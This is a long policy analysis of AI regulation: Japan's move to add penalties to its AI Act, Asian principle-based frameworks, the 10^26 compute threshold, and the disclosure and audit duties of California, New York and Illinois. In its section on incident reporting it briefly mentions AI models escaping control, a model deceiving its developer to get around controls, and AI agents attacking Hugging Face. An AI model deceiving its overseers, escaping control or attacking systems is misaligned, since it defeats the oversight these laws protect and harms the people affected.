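Japan's AI headquarters approved the guideline required by Article 13 on 19 December 2025, and the government completed its first basic plan the same month. A longer set of guidelines for businesses, which predates the Act, reached version 1.2 in March 2026. The law firm One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to treat the lack of binding rules as permission to do nothing, because these documents set the standard of conduct in practice.

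At the December meeting, Takaichi told ministers that AI was changing very fast and asked for a fuller version of the plan by the summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The June draft emphasised AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its drafters had in mind models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet approved the new plan in July, with a promise to keep the AI Act under "active and constant" review.

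Members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already called for a stronger Japanese AI safety institute in December 2025. Their proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, used Britain's institute as the benchmark. They wanted developers around the world to commission the Japanese institute to evaluate frontier models before release. These evaluations would still have been voluntary, but the state would have had staff who could judge a developer's answers.

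Article 16 worked less well. Some companies did not cooperate with government inquiries made under it, according to an official paper described by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The paper does not identify the companies or the inquiries. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that a duty to cooperate has limited force without a penalty.

### The move towards penalties

On 28 October 2026 a seven-member working group began to review the law. Some members thought that Article 16 worked in some areas and failed in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. Members also questioned whether officials could use Article 16 to ask about harm that was only likely, because it deals with harm that has already occurred. An earlier Nihon Jiji Shimbun report, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), gives these details.

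Officials then sorted AI risks into four categories, by whether the system was highly capable and whether the risk was one of a few specific, severe kinds. They proposed binding rules only for highly capable systems that pose those severe risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three categories.

The group's outline of 18 November applies to AI that could play a central part in a cyberattack or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. The rules would work as follows:

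1. A provider of such AI takes measures to keep it safe.
2. It reports serious harm to the government, and answers when the government asks for information.
3. If its safety measures fall short, the government recommends changes and can then order them.
4. The government can punish a provider that fails to report or disobeys an order.

The outline calls these penalties "indirect" because a company would be punished for refusing to deal with the government, not for developing a dangerous model or having weak safeguards as such. The proposal therefore keeps much of the existing Act's structure and adds enforcement where the Act had failed.

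The outline would cover foreign services if enough people in Japan use them. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, had argued that rules that left out foreign providers would put the burden on domestic companies. The outline is less strict for a company that only builds another developer's model into its own product, because the original developer is better placed to make the model safe.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill. The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and would let the government punish companies that disobey its orders, according to a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $628,000) and mentions prison terms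 of up to a year. That fine would be about thirty times South Korea's maximum, but still small for a frontier developer. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament, so the 2025 Act still applies to companies in Japan.

### Taiwan, India and Singapore

Other Asian governments have also relied on principles. Taiwan's legislature passed a basic law containing them in December 2025. India's technology ministry published guidelines in November 2025 and decided against a general AI law for now. Singapore has issued voluntary frameworks since 2019 and offers companies a testing toolkit called AI Verify.

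| | Principles | Duties on companies | Sanctions | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Mostly growth, with transparency and international leadership | Cooperate with government measures | None yet; penalties in draft | AI Strategic Headquarters, under the prime minister |
| Taiwan | Seven, close to the OECD's | None directly; ministries may write rules for their own fields | None in the basic law | National Science and Technology Council |
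| India | Seven "sutras", including "innovation over restraint" | None in the guidelines; existing laws apply | None in the guidelines | Technology ministry, with a proposed governance group |
| Singapore | AI should be explainable, transparent, fair and human-centred | None in the frameworks; testing is voluntary | None in the frameworks | Infocomm Media Development Authority |

The places whose columns look blank still regulate AI. In February 2026 India used its powers under an information technology law from 2000 to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, sound and video. Singapore amended its election laws in 2024 to ban deepfakes of candidates. Both governments found it easier to add a specific duty to an old statute than to give their AI principles legal force. Anyone who looks only at a country's AI principles will miss such duties, and may also credit the principles with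 rules that have other origins.

Taiwan's law is the most likely of the three to lead to further rules. It requires the digital ministry to draw up a system for classifying AI risks, which other ministries can use in their own fields. This resembles Japan's Article 13, except that Taiwan's law combines its principles with the EU's idea of risk classes.

### Do principles change anything?

A sceptic would argue that principles spread easily because they require nothing of governments and change nothing. The G20's principles fit this view. Governments as different as those of the United States and China could endorse them because each remained free to do what it had already planned. The EU, South Korea and Japan then built very different laws on similar principles, so a government's support for "accountability" is a poor guide to what its law will require.

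Japan's approach to training data supports the sceptic's case. Transparency has been an OECD principle since 2019 and part of Article 3 since 2025. Yet the government addressed generative AI training data through a code that let companies either comply or explain why they did not. In comments on the draft, the business federation Japan Association of New Economy (2026) asked which article of the AI Act the code was based on. In August 2026 the government was still only urging companies to disclose their training data, although the principles also covered overseas operators, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). The EU, by contrast, has required a public summary of training data since August 2025.

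Japan's copyright law may explain the difference. Since 2019 it has broadly allowed developers to train on protected works without permission. The government wants to encourage this practice, and compulsory disclosure would help rights holders challenge it, so disclosure could stay voluntary for a long time.

The opposing view is that principles create a shared vocabulary, institutions and informal pressure that later rules build on. The best precedent is data protection, where Japan based its 2003 privacy law for companies on the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which were also non-binding. This happened faster with the EU AI Act, where a definition that began in a non-binding OECD text now helps determine which products the Act covers.

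Incident reporting is the clearest case in AI of a principle turning into a legal duty. In 2023, the Hiroshima code called on developers to share information about incidents. In 2025, the OECD's questionnaire asked them how they did so. Japan's proposed bill would require them to report serious incidents. If parliament passes it, the change from request to duty will have taken about four years.

But the principles probably contributed little to the decision to make reporting compulsory. The working group's outline cites fears of AI-assisted attacks, which had grown during 2026, and the duties that California and the EU already impose on developers. Without these pressures, Japan might have kept its voluntary system for years, as Singapore has. The principles seem to have mattered more in preparing the government for the change. By then it had a safety institute that evaluated models, a review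 clause that put amendment on the agenda, and a record of companies refusing to answer questions. That record resulted from the Act's weakness, and it gave the working group a better argument for penalties than a foreign example could.

Companies' attitudes had changed as well. At the working group's hearing in November 2026, Anthropic called voluntary action insufficient and supported clear rules for frontier developers. Google warned against rigid rules and pre-release duties, and wanted any incident reporting limited to cases such as those that actually cause serious harm in Japan. The two companies disagreed about binding law even though both were already reporting under the voluntary Hiroshima framework.

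Anthropic also asked for reports under the Hiroshima framework to count towards any legal duty to report in Japan. Such an equivalence clause would give a voluntary questionnaire legal effect for the first time in Japan's AI law. The outline includes commitments to align Japan's rules with those abroad and to avoid duplicate filings, but does not specify whether a report to the OECD would be enough. The questionnaire would probably need changing first, because it covers how a company handles incidents in general, whereas a regulator needs to know what happened in a particular incident.

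## Do compute thresholds spread well?

In California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, duties for frontier developers begin at the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Few AI rules have spread with so little change, though Japan's AI law has no compute threshold. The 10²⁶ figure is becoming outdated, however, and the three American states can change it only by passing another law.

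### Where 10²⁶ came from

The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". This was a stopgap until the Commerce Department could set better technical conditions. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but none of the four later laws adopted it. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 10²⁶ threshold as the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators.

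SB 1047, the 2024 California bill from which South Korea took part of its frontier rule, added a cost threshold to the compute threshold. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an early version, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and would cost more than $100 million at market rates for cloud computing. If a developer trained such a model further (fine-tuning), the result counted as a separate model if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

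When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that a law about the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which uses the same compute threshold. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, and that probably mattered more to him than the threshold did.

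SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues and has no price test. A California Assembly committee first set the revenue threshold at $100 million a year, to avoid burdening smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act started from SB 1047's two tests, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts. The governor then negotiated an amendment that replaced much of the text with California's. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026. All three statutes keep the phrase "integer or floating-point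 operations" from the 2023 order. (The Illinois legislature's web page has lost the superscript and gives the threshold as "1026", which would cover practically every AI model ever built.)

South Korea offers unusually clear evidence that compute thresholds spread between jurisdictions. To explain its compute threshold, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites "overseas regulatory trends (such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard)".

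The American standard was less settled than this phrase implies. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025) shows that the ministry had already proposed 10²⁶ in drafts it released on 8 September 2025. None of the American frontier laws that now contain the figure had been signed by then. President Trump had revoked the executive order, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks after the drafts were released, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

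### The EU's lower line

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and therefore applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it considers the model dangerous enough. Lighter duties, such as technical documentation, begin at around 10²³.

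The Korean ministry knew about the lower figure, because a note in its draft decree lists 10²⁵ alongside 10²⁶. It chose 10²⁶, although the Korean Act took its overall structure from the EU. Park reports that no Korean model had reached 10²⁶, so the choice placed no burden on local companies. Their models would have been much closer to a threshold of 10²⁵.

CSIS argues that the American and European frontier AI rules developed together because the same companies, academics and campaigners advised on both, and it doubts that a Brussels effect explains their similarities. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. CSIS's account fits the dates of the compute threshold well, since the idea appeared in Washington before the EU had settled its text.

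### How to count the operations

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For every token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction counts.

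Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold but 4% below the American and Korean one. If the developer then spends another 5% of the original compute improving the model through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, the total rises to just over 10²⁶. California, New York and Illinois all count this later training, so the model becomes a frontier model in all three states even though its size hasn't changed.

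A developer can also estimate compute from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Thirty thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. According to Baker Botts, South Korea's draft guidelines allow this method as well as theoretical and statistical estimates. The methods may give slightly different results, which would matter only to a developer close to the threshold.

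The thresholds measure the total number of operations used to train a model. "FLOPs" can also mean operations per second, and CSIS and an English version of the Korean ministry's announcement both define it that way. Under that definition, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would require a computer far faster than any that companies use for training.

### What each law covers

The laws add different conditions to the number. The last column uses public estimates of training compute from May 2026.

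| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Developers that public estimates put above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later training | None for the basic duties; revenue above $500 million in the previous year for the heavier ones | OpenAI, xAI |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same revenue test; the model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; university research is exempt | OpenAI, xAI |
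| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same revenue test | OpenAI, xAI |
| South Korea, Article 32 | At least 10²⁶ | State-of-the-art technology, and risks that could broadly and seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | OpenAI and xAI on compute; the other conditions are matters of judgement |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | More than 10²⁵ | The developer can rebut the presumption; the EU can designate smaller models | OpenAI, xAI and the developers of about fifteen further models |

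The revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, so the heavier duties apply to a small laboratory inside a large company but not to a startup that has raised billions from investors and has very little revenue. The California law gives some duties to every developer that trains a frontier model, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers above the revenue threshold.

CSIS reports that by May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Park cites Epoch's estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, but calls such estimates speculative.

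Epoch's list is almost certainly too short. It predates the newest models, and developers often keep their training compute secret. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites an earlier Epoch forecast of about ten models above the line by 2026. When announcing the Illinois law, its sponsor gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the models whose developers it covers (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*), but the three models on Epoch's list included no version of Claude. The list also omitted Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the White House in spring 2026 to consider government reviews of models before release. Mythos may well have passed 10²⁶, but nobody could confirm that from the public list.

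California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report with each new model, but the report need not include the model's training compute. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that register with them. Registration duties begin in both states in January 2027, and the lists should show which companies consider themselves covered.

Under South Korea's two extra conditions, the models most clearly above the compute threshold may be among the easiest to exclude from Article 32. All three models on Epoch's list came out in 2025, so they could be considered no longer state of the art.

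### Why governments copy the number

A compute threshold is easy to copy because it is short. California's definition of a frontier model is two sentences long, and another legislature can copy it into a bill without setting up a laboratory or agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. A Massachusetts bill uses California's threshold.

Developers can also tell before training starts whether a law with a compute threshold will cover them, because they plan their computing budgets in advance. California's definition includes developers that have begun training and intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can't tell that early whether a rule that depends on a model's behaviour will apply.

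The threshold is politically attractive mainly because it exempts nearly every company. A threshold of 10²⁶ affects only a handful, most of them in California, so legislators in Albany, Springfield or Seoul can vote for it without angering many local businesses. Even the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, praised SB 53's "clear and narrow scope" in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

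A government gives up little by adopting a rule that binds no local company, so the spread of the 10²⁶ compute threshold is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than it first appears.

Josephson (2024) thought rules on training compute were unlikely to produce a California Effect, partly because the public showed little will to regulate large models. Three state legislatures have since passed laws regulating them. Josephson's other reason was that a company could stop training early and release the less-trained version wherever the rules were strict. No such case has come to light, but the present laws give companies little reason to try, since most of the duties concern documents and reports and don't require a different model.

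### Why it ages

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. The Reason Foundation roughly estimates that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need only about 2 × 10²⁵ today. A fixed threshold would then exclude new models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

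Price tests go out of date as well. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million when a legislature adopts SB 1047's definition. If the price of computing then halves, the law covers a model only if its training takes at least 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California, New York and Illinois avoided this problem by dropping the price test, though inflation will slowly lower their revenue threshold in real terms.

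All five laws count only the compute used to train a model. Developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more inference-time compute, the compute used to run a model. Park argues that inference-time compute has become as important to a model's abilities as training compute, and that South Korea should therefore reconsider its threshold. Two companies could run identical models, one giving the model a few seconds for each problem and the other several hours, and the compute test would treat them the same.

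A further difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, far below even the EU's threshold. The state laws don't mention the compute that went into the larger model, so it probably doesn't count toward the small model's total.

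New York's legislators tried to deal with this by adding a second test to the RAISE Act after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025. The test covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS, which describes R1 as a distilled model, points out that a rule about one technique would miss small, powerful models built in other ways. The final law leaves distillation out.

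A Michigan bill sets its thresholds by spending instead of by amount of compute. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. CSIS suspects that the drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind. R1's final training run reportedly cost about $6 million, not counting the many experiments that came before it. CSIS also thinks the provision may not survive, as a similar one in New York did not.

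### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. They see the threshold as a first filter that selects models for closer review, where their danger can be judged. They think a few errors are tolerable, because if the filter catches a harmless model, its developer just has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

The opposite error, missing a dangerous model, is more serious because nobody may then be required to examine it. So it matters whether a law allows officials to add models as well as remove them. The EU's law allows both, through designation and rebuttal. South Korea's extra conditions can only remove models. In the three American states, large developers covered by the filter must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but officials cannot add a model below 10²⁶.

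California considered an approach closer to the EU's. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers behind the frontier, came to pose a catastrophic risk. Even then, only a new law could have extended the rules to them. CSIS considers this slower than designation in the EU but more democratic.

Compute thresholds also need regular adjustment. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes definitions that a legislature puts in a statute from those that an agency issues as a regulation. South Korea set its threshold by regulation, so the government can change it by decree. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a state agency would also have updated the definition by regulation, every year from 2027.

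SB 53 takes the slower route, since only the legislature can change its definitions. California's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the public had until 1 June 2026 to comment, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. New York's regulator will make recommendations from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

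Agencies may not have the staff or knowledge to update compute thresholds well. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research institute, suggests assigning the updates to a competent body with enough resources. It also suggests setting the procedure and timetable in advance so companies know when to expect a change.

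Copying a threshold makes it harder to update. If California changes its number, New York and Illinois will keep the old one until their own legislatures act. California's review must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and South Korea looked to the United States when setting its own. Each government can therefore cite the others as a reason to keep 10²⁶, even if that number no longer identifies frontier models.

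### What could replace it

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology three practical aims for any new definition. A company should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Training compute does well on the first two aims but badly on the third.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, based on a feature of the developer such as its total yearly spending on AI research or on computing. A company above the threshold would be covered whatever the size of its latest model, so it could no longer avoid the rules through distillation. A company also knows its own budget in advance. Outsiders could check a listed company's spending fairly well, but a private or foreign company's much less easily. The main weakness is that the threshold could miss a small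 company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps on top of another developer's released model.

The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois already go partway in this direction. But revenue is a poorer measure than spending, since a lab may spend heavily for years before it earns anything.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. Officials or independent experts could test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon or breaks into computer networks by itself, and the developer's duties would depend on the results. Japan's working group has described the target of its proposed rules in similar terms. However, a developer learns the result only after much of the training is complete. The tests also need skilled staff, and the outcome depends on how hard the testers try. A government with a very small AI office could easily copy such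 a rule but would struggle to apply it.

A law could also base its threshold on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The law's duties would apply once a model reached a set score.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

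Like a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, perplexity has the appeal of being a single number, and it also reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens the same way, or corrects for the difference. Developers could not know the score for certain before training, and outsiders could check it only with access to the model.

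Predicting text well is also only part of what makes a model capable, so developers could game a measure of it. For example, a developer could leave a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without making it less useful to a hacker.

The measure might also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks while barely improving its prediction of text, so a laboratory close to the set score would have good reason to concentrate on it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has faults, but it does count reinforcement learning in California, New York and Illinois.

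## Do disclosure duties spread more easily than audit duties?

Disclosure duties have spread more easily so far. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks. Only Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it, and that duty starts in 2028. Developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it, while lawmakers are still working out who is competent to audit them.

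### From company policies to state law

Anthropic published an early safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In these frameworks, the developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its new models for it. The developer promises to add safeguards before going further if a model has that ability.

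At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies turned this practice into a shared pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which no government could enforce. The signatories included Samsung, Naver and China's Zhipu AI as well as the main American developers. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set. They promised much less about outside checks, agreeing only to explain what part, if any, outsiders played.

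The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gave the idea some legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties. Under the safety chapter, the developer writes a framework, gives it to the EU's AI Office and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps assess or reduce the risks. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

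California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sought to carry out the group's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach".

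SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out largely by itself, or a model's escape from control.

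SB 53 does not prescribe what a developer should say on any of the ten topics. The Seoul promise to stop if a model is too dangerous has become one of these topics, under which the developer describes how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. This is weaker than the promise because a developer can leave out a stopping rule, but stronger because SB 53 makes developers comply with their own frameworks, so the state can fine a developer that includes a stopping rule and breaks it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less. Developers may also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

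#### New York and Illinois copy the text

New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they addressed her complaint by aligning the Act with California's law.

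New York copied much more than the duties in California's law. That law opens with a finding that California is leading the world in AI, and then lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the technology's hoped-for benefits. The New York State Senate's text makes the same claim about New York and includes the same wildfire benefit. It also has small changes in wording that could matter to a court. New York developers have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California developers only have to describe how they "approach" it.

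Illinois legislators also started from California's text. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) and *HB4799* both included a public computing cluster called ILCompute, named after California's planned CalCompute, and *HB4799* also took the title of California's Act. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed into law on 6 July 2026, left out the cluster but kept the ten topics.

### Where the three laws differ

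| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
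| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision | No retaliation; an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year |

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2028 that thieves have stolen a copy of its model and that someone has been hurt as a result. The developer has until 16 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, but only until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois. It will probably write one report by 4 March and send it to all three. In practice, it then follows the stricter deadline in all three states, much as Bradford's theory predicts when a company finds it easier to follow one rule everywhere.

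All three laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. The only other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

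An AI company could have a serious security failure and no legal duty to report it to California. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes a 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the attack injured nobody and did less than catastrophic damage, OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

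The whistleblower rules apply only to staff responsible for the risk of such incidents. California gives these employees unusually strong rights in court. For instance, if an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois did not copy these rights, and MultiState notes that New York dropped the whistleblower protections that were in its earlier drafts.

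Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists three distinctive features of the Illinois law: the audit, stronger internal channels for whistleblowers, and a ban on local AI rules. All three distinguish it from New York's law, but only the audit is a large addition to California's. California already requires the same anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the employee, and overrides local rules on catastrophic risk.

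### What an Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to begin. The law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the earliest reports will probably appear during 2028.

The auditor mainly has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section. Compliance includes publishing a framework on all ten topics, following it, issuing a report with each new model, sending the state summaries of risks from internal use, and making no misleading statements about any of this. If the developer promises in its framework to test for cyberattack skills before every release, the auditor can ask to see the tests. The auditor's report must also assess the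 developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority.

The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, and applies it honestly, could pass every year.

Illinois does not license auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with accountants, but may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

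Access to secrets is a harder problem. The law lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site, take no notes and keep the contents confidential. These conditions protect trade secrets but could make it hard for an auditor to document a finding that the developer disputes.

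Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but apparently still with redactions. A separate clause keeps any unredacted copy they hold out of public records, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

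A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company with revenue just above the law's $500 million threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A bad audit report carries no penalty in itself, but it would give the attorney general evidence that the developer had broken its own framework, a violation that does carry one.

### Europe tests models, and California designates auditors

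The EU code and California's SB 813 also bring in outsiders, though neither creates a duty like Illinois's.

| | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | The developer's compliance | The model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law |
| Whether a developer has to use one | Yes, every year | Signatories usually do | No |
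| Who qualifies | A competent third party with no financial interest | An adequately qualified independent evaluator | An auditor that the state has designated |

Developers that sign the EU code agree to have independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The second exception suggests that evaluators may be scarce. The code demands more scrutiny of the model itself than Illinois's law does, because an outsider tests what the model can do, but developers can avoid its requirement more easily.

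The EU also appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June 2026. According to The Next Web, the panel can warn the Commission that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, which allows the Commission to investigate, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand a developer's documents. The panel advises officials and does not carry out routine audits.

#### How SB 813 became voluntary

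Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which no company has to use. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses, and create a procedure for removing organizations that lose their competence or integrity.

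CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records earlier, more ambitious versions of the bill. In one, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version replaced this with a state commission on AI standards. Under that version, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, auditors could have assessed a model against an "advanced safety standard" as well as against the law.

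The legislature removed the commission and the state standards from the bill on 24 August 2026. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The bill no longer had its main incentive to be audited, and it never included a penalty for refusing.

Newsom also signed AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and integrity. Gizmodo's headline, *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, suggests that neither law threatened developers much. However, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that had also lobbied the South Korean government against compulsory certification, still opposed SB 813 five days before it passed.

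The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group, independent evaluation of AI. The bill carries out half of that recommendation, because California will have a list of approved evaluators but developers will decide whether to hire them.

### Why legislatures keep one duty and drop the other

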